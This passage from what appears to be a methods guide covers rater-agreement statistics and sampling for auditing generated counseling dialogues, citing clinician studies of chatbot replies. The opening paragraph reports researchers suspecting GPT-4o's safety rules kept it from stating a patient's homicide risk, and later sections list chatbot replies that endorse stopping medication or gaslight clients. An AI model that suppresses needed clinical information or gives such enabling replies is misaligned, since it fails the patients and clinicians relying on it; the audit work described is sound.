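Large gaps between the two kinds of agreement also occur in practice. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, agreement averaged 0.97 on the absence of a finding but only 0.25 on its presence. The published *PSYCHE* figures imply agreement of roughly 0.2 on "inappropriate" ratings. All ten psychiatrists did rate one element inappropriate, the homicide risk of the patient with bipolar disorder. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's safety rules prevented it from expressing that risk. The psychiatrists split evenly on some subtler elements, such as how much insight the patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder had into their illness.

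### The dispute over AC1

Defenders of AC1 object that kappa drops when raters work on a good dataset, even if they are just as accurate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) plots both statistics as one category becomes more common and the raters' accuracy stays the same. Kappa fell noticeably once that category passed about 60%, while AC1 stayed close to the observed agreement.

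Suppose two psychologists independently judge a set of dialogues, and each correctly classifies 95% of the sound ones and 95% of the defective ones. If half of the dialogues are defective, their kappa will be about 0.81. If only 5% are defective, it will be about 0.45, even though the psychologists are just as accurate and still agree about 90% of the time.

The main critique of AC1 is Vach and Gerke's *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (2023). They point out that when two raters have the same pass rate, AC1's figure for chance agreement is the rate at which independent raters would disagree. As ratings become more lopsided, this figure falls and AC1 rises, even though chance agreement becomes more likely. Two raters who passed 90% of dialogues at random would have an AC1 of 0.78, or 0.98 if they passed 99%. Kappa would be zero in both cases. Vach and Gerke also consider two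 raters who each fail ten dialogues in 100, but never the same one. That is the lowest agreement possible at those pass rates, but AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

Gwet's method assumes that raters seldom guess when their ratings are lopsided. That isn't always reasonable, because a tired psychologist who passes almost every dialogue without reading closely also produces lopsided ratings, and an audit needs to be able to detect this.

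Some of the defenders' own data support the critics. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), Wongpakaran, Gwet and colleagues studied pairs of clinicians who assessed 67 patients for personality disorders. In four of the comparisons, kappa was zero although the clinicians agreed on 88% to 90% of patients, and AC1 was between 0.86 and 0.89. Each of these comparisons covered only eight or ten patients, and one clinician diagnosed the disorder in a single patient while the other diagnosed it in none. The clinicians may well have been competent, but these comparisons include no patient whom both diagnosed with the disorder.

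Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify the design of 57 clinical trials. Kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The researchers explain that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognize the less common designs and tended to choose the usual one. They still recommend AC1, but here the low kappa reflected a real problem with the ratings. In a counseling audit, the same problem would mean that psychologists passed dialogues because they did not recognize the faults.

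The defenders are right that a low kappa does not prove that raters are bad. Vanbelle and colleagues define reliability as the ability to distinguish between patients within a particular population, so it depends on the population as well as the raters. The two 95%-accurate psychologists are less reliable in this sense when defects are rare. This matters because about half of the dialogues each psychologist fails are sound when 5% of all dialogues are defective, compared with about one in 20 when half are defective.

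In simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. The three researchers therefore recommend it for small, skewed samples. However, replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model, as *Multi-Label Agreement* notes, so the two coefficients don't measure the same thing.

Researchers still interpret high agreement with a low kappa in opposite ways. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked the labels on 25 records of AI agents at work. They agreed 92.6% of the time with a kappa of 0.067, and the researchers added prevalence-adjusted kappa as a more informative measure. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models rated health answers. The models nearly always gave the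 same rating in one category, but the paper concludes from the low kappas that they did not agree on which answers to flag. The second interpretation is more useful for a safety audit, because the team mainly needs to know whether its raters can find the bad dialogues.

### Why kappa's labels do not fit AC1

Many papers describe AC1 with the Landis and Koch labels, which were meant for kappa. On that scale, the two raters who pass 90% of dialogues at random have "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke reject this practice, as do Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*.

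Switching from kappa to AC1 can improve the label given to the agreement, such as "substantial", without any change in the ratings. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, one rater agreed with a senior colleague on 91.2% of 1,170 yes-or-no decisions. Kappa was 0.63 ("substantial"), while AC1 was 0.885 ("almost perfect"). *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video dataset in which checkers found most items acceptable, reports only percentage agreement (91%) and AC1 (0.879), but uses the kappa scale to call the result "substantial to near-perfect". A team that reports AC1 should give the number without a label from the kappa scale.

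### What to report

The full table of ratings is the most useful thing to publish. With two raters and a pass-or-fail question, it has only four numbers, from which readers can calculate any statistic they prefer. The table also shows whether one rater is stricter. Observed agreement, prevalence-adjusted kappa, AC1 and both specific agreements don't show this, because they would have been the same if all ten of A and B's disagreements had gone the same way.

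Alongside the table, the team should report observed agreement, kappa and specific agreement, with their intervals:

| Statistic for A and B | Value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.73 |
| Agreement on passes | 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| Agreement on fails | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.74 |

The interval for fails is wide because it depends on only 15 dialogues. One way to calculate it starts with the share of those 15 that both psychologists failed, which is 5/15, or 0.33. Wilson's method gives an interval of 0.15 to 0.58 for that share. Vanbelle and colleagues show that a share J corresponds to a specific agreement of 2J ÷ (1 + J). Applying this formula to each end gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.74 for specific agreement on fails.

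With three or more raters, the team can publish how many dialogues received each possible number of passes, plus a table for each pair of raters if the same people rated every dialogue. Specific agreement is then calculated from pairs of ratings of the same dialogue. In the three-psychologist example, it is 0.95 for passes and 0.61 for fails.

AC1 is reasonable to report alongside kappa but is a poor replacement for it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of posts about the loss of the chatbot model GPT-4o, uses AC1 as its main statistic but also reports several others. Two coders applied ten yes-or-no labels to 1,482 posts, with average agreement of 94.9%, an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of about 0.51. The study also reports agreement on positive labels, which shows how well the coders agreed on the rare ones. Geijer and colleagues advise reporting at least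 two statistics, which should support the same conclusion. The statistics often disagree when ratings are skewed, and a team that publishes only the higher one withholds the more worrying result.

### Testing raters with known failures

Even the full table cannot show how good the raters are. If 20 of the 100 dialogues are defective, and A and B each independently catch half of them and never fail a sound dialogue, then on average both fail five dialogues, each fails another five alone, and both pass 85. These are exactly the counts in the running example. The two 95%-accurate psychologists would produce nearly the same table if only 5% of the dialogues were defective. An agreement statistic cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the counts in the table.

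A team can distinguish them by mixing in dialogues it already knows are defective. Good candidates are dialogues that a filter rejected from the same generator's output, once a clinician outside the rating panel confirms that they fail the guideline. The team can also damage a sound dialogue, for example by deleting the counselor's question about immediate danger, but it should not show the same raters the original. The known failures should look like the other dialogues and appear in random order among them.

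The share of known failures that a rater flags estimates that rater's sensitivity. If the team adds 30 known failures, a psychologist who catches 95% of defects will flag about 28, and one who catches half will flag about 15. The Wilson intervals for those counts, 79% to 98% and 33% to 67%, don't overlap, so 30 dialogues are enough to tell the two raters apart. A rater who failed one dialogue in ten without reading any would flag about three.

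The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the team included. Raters who catch every counselor who encourages self-harm may still miss one who subtly reinforces a client's hopelessness, so the known failures should include both obvious and subtle faults. Raters who know some dialogues are planted may also become suspicious and fail more of the sound ones. Including dialogues that clinicians have already confirmed as sound makes it easier to detect such wrongly failed dialogues.

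The team must leave the known failures out of the pass rate because it chose how many to add. Suppose A and B each flag 28 of the 30 known failures, including 27 that both flag. Counting all 130 dialogues would lower each psychologist's pass rate from 90% to 71%, and with 100 known failures instead of 30 it would fall below 50%, although the dataset had not changed. Including the 30 would also raise kappa from 0.44 to 0.78, only because there would be more failures to agree on. The team should therefore calculate the pass rate, observed agreement, kappa and specific agreement from the random sample alone, and report each rater's sensitivity separately.

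## Why qualified clinicians disagree and what to do about it

Planting failures in dialogues reveals raters who overlook faults, but it helps less when two psychologists notice the same line and one considers it good practice while the other fails the dialogue for it. Some disagreements reflect differences of principle, and a team that treats these as mistakes will try to fix them with training that cannot work. Others come from badly worded questions, which will stay in place if the team attributes every disagreement to principle.

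### Agreement in psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists have measured their agreement on diagnoses for decades, which gives a rough idea of what to expect. Before DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, came out in 2013, researchers tested its criteria at 11 academic centers. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports that two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. Florian Seemüller, in a collection of psychiatrists' views titled *DSM-5*, lists kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder. For major depression, one of the most common diagnoses, *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives 0.28.

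Psychiatric News (2012) reported that six diagnoses in the DSM-5 field trials, including major depression, had relatively low reliability, which the trials classed as "questionable" but acceptable. David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, attributed this partly to the trials' attention to new diagnoses that often occur with depression and anxiety. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, adds that clinicians had to decide after a single interview, with very little information from anyone else.

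An audit could reach higher agreement than these figures because its raters all read the same transcript, whereas a patient may tell two interviewers different things. But raters cannot ask the client a follow-up question, which could lower agreement. The figures are most useful for seeing how widely kappas ranged within one profession, depending on what the clinicians had to decide.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

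In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had each answered 90 invented messages from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, with a written description of each score. They first spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practicing on other examples, then worked independently without knowing which model had written each reply.

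After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and found three different ideas of a good reply. One psychiatrist put safety first and generally favored replies that avoided harm, even if they had little therapeutic value. Another cared most about engagement, meaning whether the person would keep talking and seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a real failure. The third emphasized culture, because a reply that suits one community may be wrong for another, and wanted chatbots to be open about their limits.

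| Factor | ICC | Mean score, safety-first psychiatrist | Mean score, engagement-focused | Mean score, culture-focused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
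| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual threshold for "poor" reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise the values to between 0.22 and 0.56, but Jafari and colleagues object that such an average may match nobody's clinical judgment.

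The raters disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limitations and when to see a professional. The culture-focused psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2. The safety-first psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the culture-focused psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2. In the interviews, the culture-focused psychiatrist said a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The safety-first psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

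Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as one psychiatrist scoring replies high when others scored them low, but a difference in strictness alone can produce a negative value. Suppose one rater always gives a 2 and two others always give a 4. Ratings of the same reply then differ more often than ratings drawn at random from the whole pool, because some random pairs come from the same rater and so match. Alpha would be −0.5, although nobody ranked the replies in the opposite order. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists tended, very weakly, to rank the replies the same way.

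Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement over boundaries to conflicting values, and the interviews support this, but their rubric also contributed. A score of 2 meant that the reply had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment. A 4 meant that it stated its role clearly and recommended professional care when warranted. A reply that never mentions being an AI but sensibly suggests seeing a doctor fits neither description, so each psychiatrist had to decide whether the missing disclaimer or the sensible referral mattered more.

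The harm scores are also hard to interpret. In Jafari and colleagues' rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, but they take the culture-focused psychiatrist's high scores as a sign that this psychiatrist saw the most danger. Their reading would fit the psychiatrist's low scores for empathy and boundaries. If the psychiatrist followed the rubric, though, the high scores mean the replies were nearly always safe, although impersonal and unclear about their limits.

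Suicide and self-harm were among the topics the psychiatrists disagreed about most. Their scores deviated by an average of 0.598 points on replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues call these the most disputed topics, though their figure for hallucinations, 0.602, is slightly higher. The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.256, and each category had only 36 replies. Part of this difference may reflect real variation in the quality of the replies, since a reply to a suicidal person can go wrong in more serious ways, so scores can differ more.

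The study has only one psychiatrist per outlook, so the effect of an outlook can't be separated from one person's strictness. None of the psychiatrists rated a reply twice, so nobody knows how consistent each was. Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that, in at least one careful study, experts disagreed too much for their combined scores to serve as the truth.

### Six clinicians who mostly agreed

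*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), a second study from the same year, had a very different result. It tested VERA-MH with six licensed clinicians at Spring Health, the company that developed VERA-MH. Language models played users with ten profiles, from no suicide risk to immediate danger, and talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 for up to 20 turns. One psychologist and two counselors or therapists independently rated each of the 90 conversations.

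The clinicians filled in a 30-item form. Their answers determined a rating on each of five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal but with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. The clinicians had trained beforehand, and the researchers checked agreement and gave general feedback after every 30 conversations.

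Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.82. It was 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.78 after 60, which shows little sign of drift. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings might have drifted more without the feedback. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of the 450 ratings (74.7%).

In 27.5% of the 229 remaining disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". Disagreeing on a single item could cause this, because the most serious problem on the form determined the rating for the whole dimension.

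| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they rated | One reply to one message | A conversation of up to 20 turns |
| Topic | Ten kinds of risk | Suicide risk only |
| Form | Eight five-point scales | 30 specific items, leading to four ratings on five dimensions |
| Raters | Three psychiatrists, chosen for different backgrounds | Six clinicians from one employer |
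| Preparation | One 90-minute session | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
| Range of ratings | Mostly in the upper half of the scale | Spread across all four ratings |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all questions together | 0.147 | 0.77 |

Topic does not explain the gap in agreement between the two studies. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, which divided Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists more than almost anything else, so clinicians can agree about how a chatbot handles suicide, at least under some conditions. The statistic also explains little, since both studies report alpha.

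The range of quality being rated probably explains a good deal of the difference in agreement scores between audits. In VERA-MH, 31% of the ratings were "best practice", 34% "suboptimal", 24% "high potential for harm" and 12% "not relevant", so two clinicians would agree by chance only 28% of the time. They actually agreed 83% of the time, which gives a chance-corrected agreement of (0.83 − 0.28) ÷ (1 − 0.28), or about 0.77. If they had agreed equally often in a pass-or-fail audit where 90% of the ratings were passes, Fleiss' kappa would have been about 0.06. The scores from Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists varied much less, particularly on harm, where the averages were between 3.9 and 4.8.

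The rating form is another likely cause. "Did the chatbot ask a clear, direct question about safety?" leaves less to personal judgment than a five-point scale for empathy. Belli and colleagues also found that their clinicians rated more consistently with a sequence of specific questions. The VERA-MH rubric settles the dispute about disclaimers with a rule. A chatbot that fails to remind users it is an AI gets "suboptimal", not "high potential for harm". Clinicians who agree on that rating are applying the same rule, but they may not all think the rule is right.

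Nobody has tested how much the training, the feedback and the shared employer each contributed. The direct test would have both groups of clinicians rate the same material with both forms. It is also unclear whether longer transcripts improve agreement. Jafari and colleagues suggest that several turns might give raters useful context or just more to disagree about. Bentley and colleagues noticed during practice ratings that clinicians were less consistent on chatbots with longer, more complex replies.

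### Adherence and alliance ruptures

Experts can also agree much more on one quality of the same dialogues than on others. *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to generate 6,000 motivational interviewing dialogues. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology scored 120 of them, 20 per model, from 1 to 5 on coherence, depth, progress, naturalness, empathy and adherence to motivational interviewing. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.51 overall and 0.79 for adherence.

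One plausible reason is that motivational interviewing has unusually concrete standards. Its coding manual recommends, for example, at least twice as many reflections as questions. Alternatively, the models may have differed more on adherence than on empathy. They scored from 53% to 81% on an automatic measure of how closely the counselor's techniques matched the recommended mix. For empathy, the experts gave two of the models average scores of 4.97 and 4.95, so scores for those models could barely vary between dialogues.

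Chai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues*, studied a less concrete subject, alliance ruptures. These are strains in the working relationship between client and counselor, as when a client who feels pressed for details starts giving shorter answers. Twenty licensed therapists rated 20 generated episodes, with five therapists per episode. They judged how plausible the client's reactions were and how well the counselor repaired the relationship and adjusted the treatment plan. Average scores were between 3.52 and 3.72 out of 5.

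The researchers describe the therapists' agreement as moderate, based on a statistic called r_wg, which was between 0.54 and 0.67. It compares the variance among raters of one episode with the variance expected if they had picked scores at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale:

r_wg = 1 − (variance among raters ÷ 2)

Unlike kappa or the ICC, r_wg does not depend on whether raters can tell episodes apart. Therapists who tossed a coin between 3 and 4 for every episode would average an r_wg of about 0.88. The published figures suggest that these therapists hardly distinguished between episodes. On the plausibility of the client's first reaction, an r_wg of 0.60 implies a variance of 0.80 among therapists rating the same episode, while the variance of all 100 ratings was 0.76. Scores for the same episode therefore differed about as much as scores for different episodes, so the ICC would be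 near zero. The other four items show the same pattern. The episodes may have been similar in quality, since they all came from one simulator, but "moderate agreement" here is compatible with the low ICCs that Jafari and colleagues found.

### Finding the cause

When a question is vague, raters who agree on other questions disagree on that one, and their written reasons show that they interpreted it differently. In *Move by Move* (2026), by Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, five psychologists labeled what a therapist was doing in each turn, without judging how well. Alpha was 0.59 for "skill building" and 0.34 for "challenge", although the two labels were similarly common. The same psychologists used both labels on the same transcripts, so the lower alpha reflects the category more than their competence.

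The usual remedy is to split a broad question into narrower ones. "Are the boundaries appropriate?" could become "Does the counselor state that it is an AI?" and "Does it recommend professional help when the client needs it?" Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists would probably give the same answers to the new questions, even if they still disagreed about whether a reply should fail for omitting the AI statement. At least one of the raters who test the new wording should be someone who did not take part in the earlier discussions.

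**Careless rating.** A careless rater contradicts their own earlier ratings, misses planted failures, and often withdraws a rating when someone points to the relevant line. Agreement statistics cannot detect carelessness, because 332 identical scores could come from a strict psychiatrist or from one who had stopped reading. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the interview makes strictness the better explanation, but having the psychiatrist rate some replies twice would have given stronger evidence. The engagement-focused psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which may mean that one overall impression determined both.

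When VERA-MH's clinicians split two to one, the psychologist dissented in only 7 of 113 cases, although chance would predict about 38. This does not show that the counselors and therapists were careless, but it is a reason to examine individual raters. If a rater proves inconsistent, shorter sessions may help. If shorter sessions do not help, another clinician should rate that person's dialogues again.

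Sometimes careful raters who understand the question disagree because they lack context and imagine different clients. One psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study described having to picture the recipient of each reply, knowing that a colleague might picture someone else. Raters in this position tend to flag their answers as uncertain or write that the answer depends on the client's age, history or support at home.

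*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that, in general medicine, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a case lacked information that could have resolved the uncertainty. The odds were no higher when a case was medically ambiguous in a way that more information would not have resolved. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so supplying it is unlikely to eliminate disagreement.

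Teams that audit generated dialogues have an advantage here because they usually have the profile or case notes behind each one. Chai and colleagues gave their therapists the client's profile and treatment plan. But raters should see only what the counselor in the dialogue could have known. A rater who reads in the profile that the client is not suicidal may excuse a counselor who ignored an ambiguous remark about death, even though the counselor could not have known the remark was harmless.

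Disagreements that come from different clinical values remain after the team has clarified the question, supplied the context and asked the raters to look again. Each rater is consistent and can state a rule that predicts their ratings of new dialogues. The team can check for this kind of disagreement by asking raters to predict each other's ratings. If a safety-first psychiatrist can predict which replies a culture-focused one will mark down for lacking a disclaimer, they understand each other and disagree about the standard. More training is then the wrong remedy, because it can only succeed by persuading one of them to abandon a defensible position. The person responsible for the dataset has to choose a standard and publish it.

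The other causes of disagreement are easier to test and fix, so a team should rule them out before concluding that its raters hold different values. Jafari and colleagues make a good case that different values explain the dispute over disclaimers, but they did not reword the question or collect repeated ratings.

### Keeping disagreement and still deciding

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion or adjudication would have helped. Their psychiatrists had already practiced together, and more discussion might have produced conformity instead of better judgment. Adjudication, they argue, also assumes a correct answer, which may not exist. As one psychiatrist put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." The researchers recommend asking experts to declare their clinical outlook before they start, keeping ratings separate by outlook, and using strong disagreement to trigger human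 review or more cautious behavior by the AI system.

Keeping the individual ratings is clearly right, but developers still have to decide whether to include each dialogue in the training data and whether a chatbot trained on that data should tend to mention that it is an AI. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging the ratings as a policy choice. Being cautious in disputed cases is also a policy choice, because it favors the strictest rater. If any score below 3 for boundaries meant rejection, their culture-focused psychiatrist alone would reject at least 92% of the replies.

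Simplifying the scale would not avoid this disagreement. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (2026) groups three experts' scores for 267 AI replies as inadequate (1 or 2) or adequate (3 to 5). This removes disputes between a 4 and a 5, but the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers was mostly between a 2 and a 4, which would still fall in different categories.

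A team has much less to decide if it first separates mistakes from differences of principle. Suppose psychologists A and B review the ten dialogues they disagreed about in the running example. In seven, one of them had missed a fault and now agrees that the dialogue fails. In the other three, the counselor gave a suicidal client a crisis line number without asking about immediate danger. A believes the counselor must always ask, while B accepts the referral as sufficient. The pass rate is now 85% by A's standard and 88% by B's.

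The team can publish both figures, the original ratings, and the reason the figures differ. It still has to choose a standard for release, but it now has to settle one specific rule instead of ten unexplained disagreements. If it adopts A's standard, it should search the unread dialogues for the same pattern or change the generation prompt.

A majority vote is a poor way to choose the standard, because the result would depend on whether the team happened to hire more clinicians who share A's view or B's. It is better to base the standard on the intended use of the data. A team building a tool for a crisis line has good reason to require the question about danger. The choice is harder for a general-purpose chatbot, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, because its developers cannot know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

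### When everyone agrees

Clinicians can agree closely because they overlook the same problems. Bentley and colleagues warn that agreement may have been inflated because their clinicians all worked for the same employer, and coworkers tend to share procedures, a workplace culture and guidelines on managing risk. If those guidelines treat a referral as sufficient, six clinicians could pass every dialogue in which the counselor gives a phone number and asks no questions. They would agree perfectly, but clinicians trained elsewhere might fail the same dialogues.

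Training can have a similar effect, since raters who learn the same answers to borderline cases will also repeat any errors in those answers. The rating form can have this effect too. If a checklist has no question about culture, its results will never include the culture-focused psychiatrist's concern about advice that suits one community but not another. Removing the questions that raters dispute improves the agreement statistics, but it may also remove the subject that clinicians most need to discuss with each other.

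An outside rater is the simplest check. Bentley and colleagues recommend repeating their study with clinicians from other organizations, and a small audit could add one psychologist with a different employer and therapeutic training. Jafari and colleagues note that patients, caregivers and peer support workers may also judge replies differently from psychiatrists. The form should end with an open question about anything harmful or inappropriate that the other questions missed. If the outside rater repeatedly names a problem the regular raters missed, the team should investigate it, even if kappa falls as a result.

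## What a small audit can miss about safety and quality

An extra rater can only flag a harmful dialogue that is in the sample. Suppose that in 50 of the 10,000 dialogues in the running example, the counselor gives harmful advice, such as telling a client to stop taking prescribed medication. A random sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing none of those 50, in which case even perfect raters would not find the harmful advice.

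### The chance of finding rare harm

Real raters also miss some of the harm they read. If a share f of the dataset is harmful and raters catch a share s of harmful dialogues (their sensitivity), a randomly drawn dialogue has a probability of f × s of producing a correct flag. For n dialogues:

Chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − f × s)ⁿ

Here f is 0.005. If raters catch 70% of harmful dialogues, f × s is 0.0035, and the chance that 100 dialogues produce no flag is 0.9965¹⁰⁰, or about 70%. To find the sample size that gives a 95% chance of at least one flag, the team solves for n:

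n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − f × s) = 2.996 ÷ 0.003506 ≈ 855

| Share of harmful dialogues that raters catch | Chance of no flag in 100 dialogues | Dialogues needed for a 95% chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 598 |
| 70% | 70% | 855 |
| 50% | 78% | 1,197 |
| 30% | 86% | 1,996 |

At ten minutes per dialogue, a psychologist would need more than 140 hours to read 855 dialogues. Finding no problems in a small sample is weaker evidence of safety when raters miss some problems. If raters catch only 70% of problem dialogues and find none in a sample of 100, the rule-of-three upper limit on the true problem rate rises from about 3% to 4.2%.

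Veterinary researchers use the same reasoning to look for infections that few animals carry. *Baseline molecular surveillance of monkeypox virus in wildlife and exotic animals* tested 1,248 samples from Thailand. If 0.5% of the animals carried the virus and the test never missed it, that many samples would give a 99.8% chance of at least one positive. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives a more exact formula for samples drawn without replacement, which reduces the sample size for the counseling dataset from 855 to about 830.

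A second psychologist can help if the team counts a flag from either one. If each catches 70% of problems and their misses are independent, together they catch 91%, and the required sample falls to 657. But psychologists with similar training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain is probably smaller.

Raters also flag some sound dialogues by mistake. If they do this 1% of the time, 855 dialogues will produce eight or nine false flags and about three correct ones. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes methods that allow for such false positives by setting a cutoff for the number of positive results. With only about a dozen flagged dialogues, it is simpler for an audit team to have another clinician check each one.

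### Oversampling high-risk topics

Most teams can't read 855 dialogues, but they can sample more heavily where harm is most likely. In the earlier stratified sampling example, the team read 50 of the 500 crisis dialogues and 50 others. If 40 of the 50 harmful dialogues are in the crisis group, raters with 70% sensitivity have about a 95% chance of flagging at least one harmful dialogue, compared with 30% for a simple random sample of 100.

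The benefit of oversampling depends on whether the team has guessed correctly where the harm is. If only 15 of the 50 harmful dialogues are in the crisis group, the chance of a flag falls to 70%. If none are, it falls to 17%, lower than with simple random sampling. This could happen if the generator handled suicide carefully but encouraged extreme dieting in dialogues tagged as "self-esteem". A safer design oversamples several kinds of risk and includes some random dialogues from the rest of the dataset.

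A random sample of conversations may reveal little about risk when the riskiest conversations are rare. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Clinicians read a random 600 and found suicide or self-harm content in only six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six, so the researchers put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.5% of all conversations. That limit offers little reassurance, because even a chatbot that never offered crisis resources would have failed in only about 1% of conversations. Among conversations that did involve suicide or self-harm, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

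The researchers also searched all 20,000 conversations with automated tools, and clinicians reviewed those that a model judge had flagged but Ash's safety classifier had missed. They confirmed that 80 were about suicide or self-harm, including three in which Ash gave no crisis resources. A random sample of 600 had about a 9% chance of including at least one of those three.

### Harm that resembles good counseling

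*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave as counselors. It classified harm by seven categories, such as blaming the client, and by four roles that the counselor can play in it. The three combinations of category and role on which annotators agreed least all involved the enabler role, in which a counselor supports or permits harm without openly causing it.

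| Harm | The client | The counselor's reply | The danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a false belief | Says herbal supplements work as well as antidepressants and would rather take those | Says some people do prefer natural approaches | The client may stop taking prescribed medication |
| Covert blame | Admits to staying out late and skipping classes | Asks if an aspiring lawyer should behave like that | The client's ambition becomes a reproach |
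| Gaslighting (making someone doubt their own perceptions) | Says a partner who reads their messages is now checking their location too | Wonders if noticing this so often is part of a pattern in how they experience the relationship | The client may doubt real signs of control |

All three replies are polite, and the first sounds accepting, as counselors usually try to be. The annotators did not recognize the second as blame at first. Lee and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that even trained clinicians can overlook such harm.

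Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. In a milder example of gaslighting, a client believes coworkers are deliberately leaving them out of meetings, and the counselor gently suggests considering other explanations. CBT counselors do this routinely, so a rater who passes that reply may be right. The ranking is also rough if it comes from the 100 dialogues that two experts rated to check the model judge, because the 28 combinations of category and role would average fewer than four dialogues each.

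Subtle harm requires a larger sample because raters miss more of it. If they catch only 30% of it, they need to read about 2,000 dialogues instead of 855. If their guideline doesn't mention omissions and they all pass replies like the one about supplements, they will miss this kind of harm however many dialogues they read. It would help more to ask raters a specific question, such as whether the counselor corrects false claims about medication or physical danger before the session ends.

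Other faults take specialist knowledge to recognize. In prolonged exposure, the therapist helps a client recount a traumatic memory in detail until it becomes less distressing. *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* gives examples of generated therapists who praised the client's insight partway through, let the client avoid the memory, or told part of the story themselves. Praise at that moment interrupts the treatment, even though it sounds supportive. A psychologist without training in prolonged exposure could easily miss all of these faults. A licensed psychotherapist reviewed the examples, but the researchers did not measure agreement between raters, so it is unclear how consistently specialists would recognize them.

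### Defects that appear only across many dialogues

A generated client who explains everything in the first message is believable, but a dataset in which nearly every client does so is a problem, as is one in which nearly every dialogue ends happily. *CounselTraj* compared generated datasets with dialogues in which people played or wrote at least one speaker. A model labeled the function of each client utterance in up to 500 dialogues per dataset.

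| Dataset | Who produced the client's lines | Average exchanges per dialogue | Short answers | Brief acknowledgments, such as "mm-hm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KokoroChat | Trained counselors in role-play | 36 | 16.5% | 8.8% |
| AnnoMI | People in counseling videos | 36 | 15.1% | 12.4% |
| PsyDial | A model, around real counselors' lines | 38 | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| PsyDTCorpus | A model | 18 | 3.0% | 0% |
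| CACTUS | A model | 15 | 2.0% | 0% |
| CPsyCounD | A model | 8 | 2.2% | 0% |
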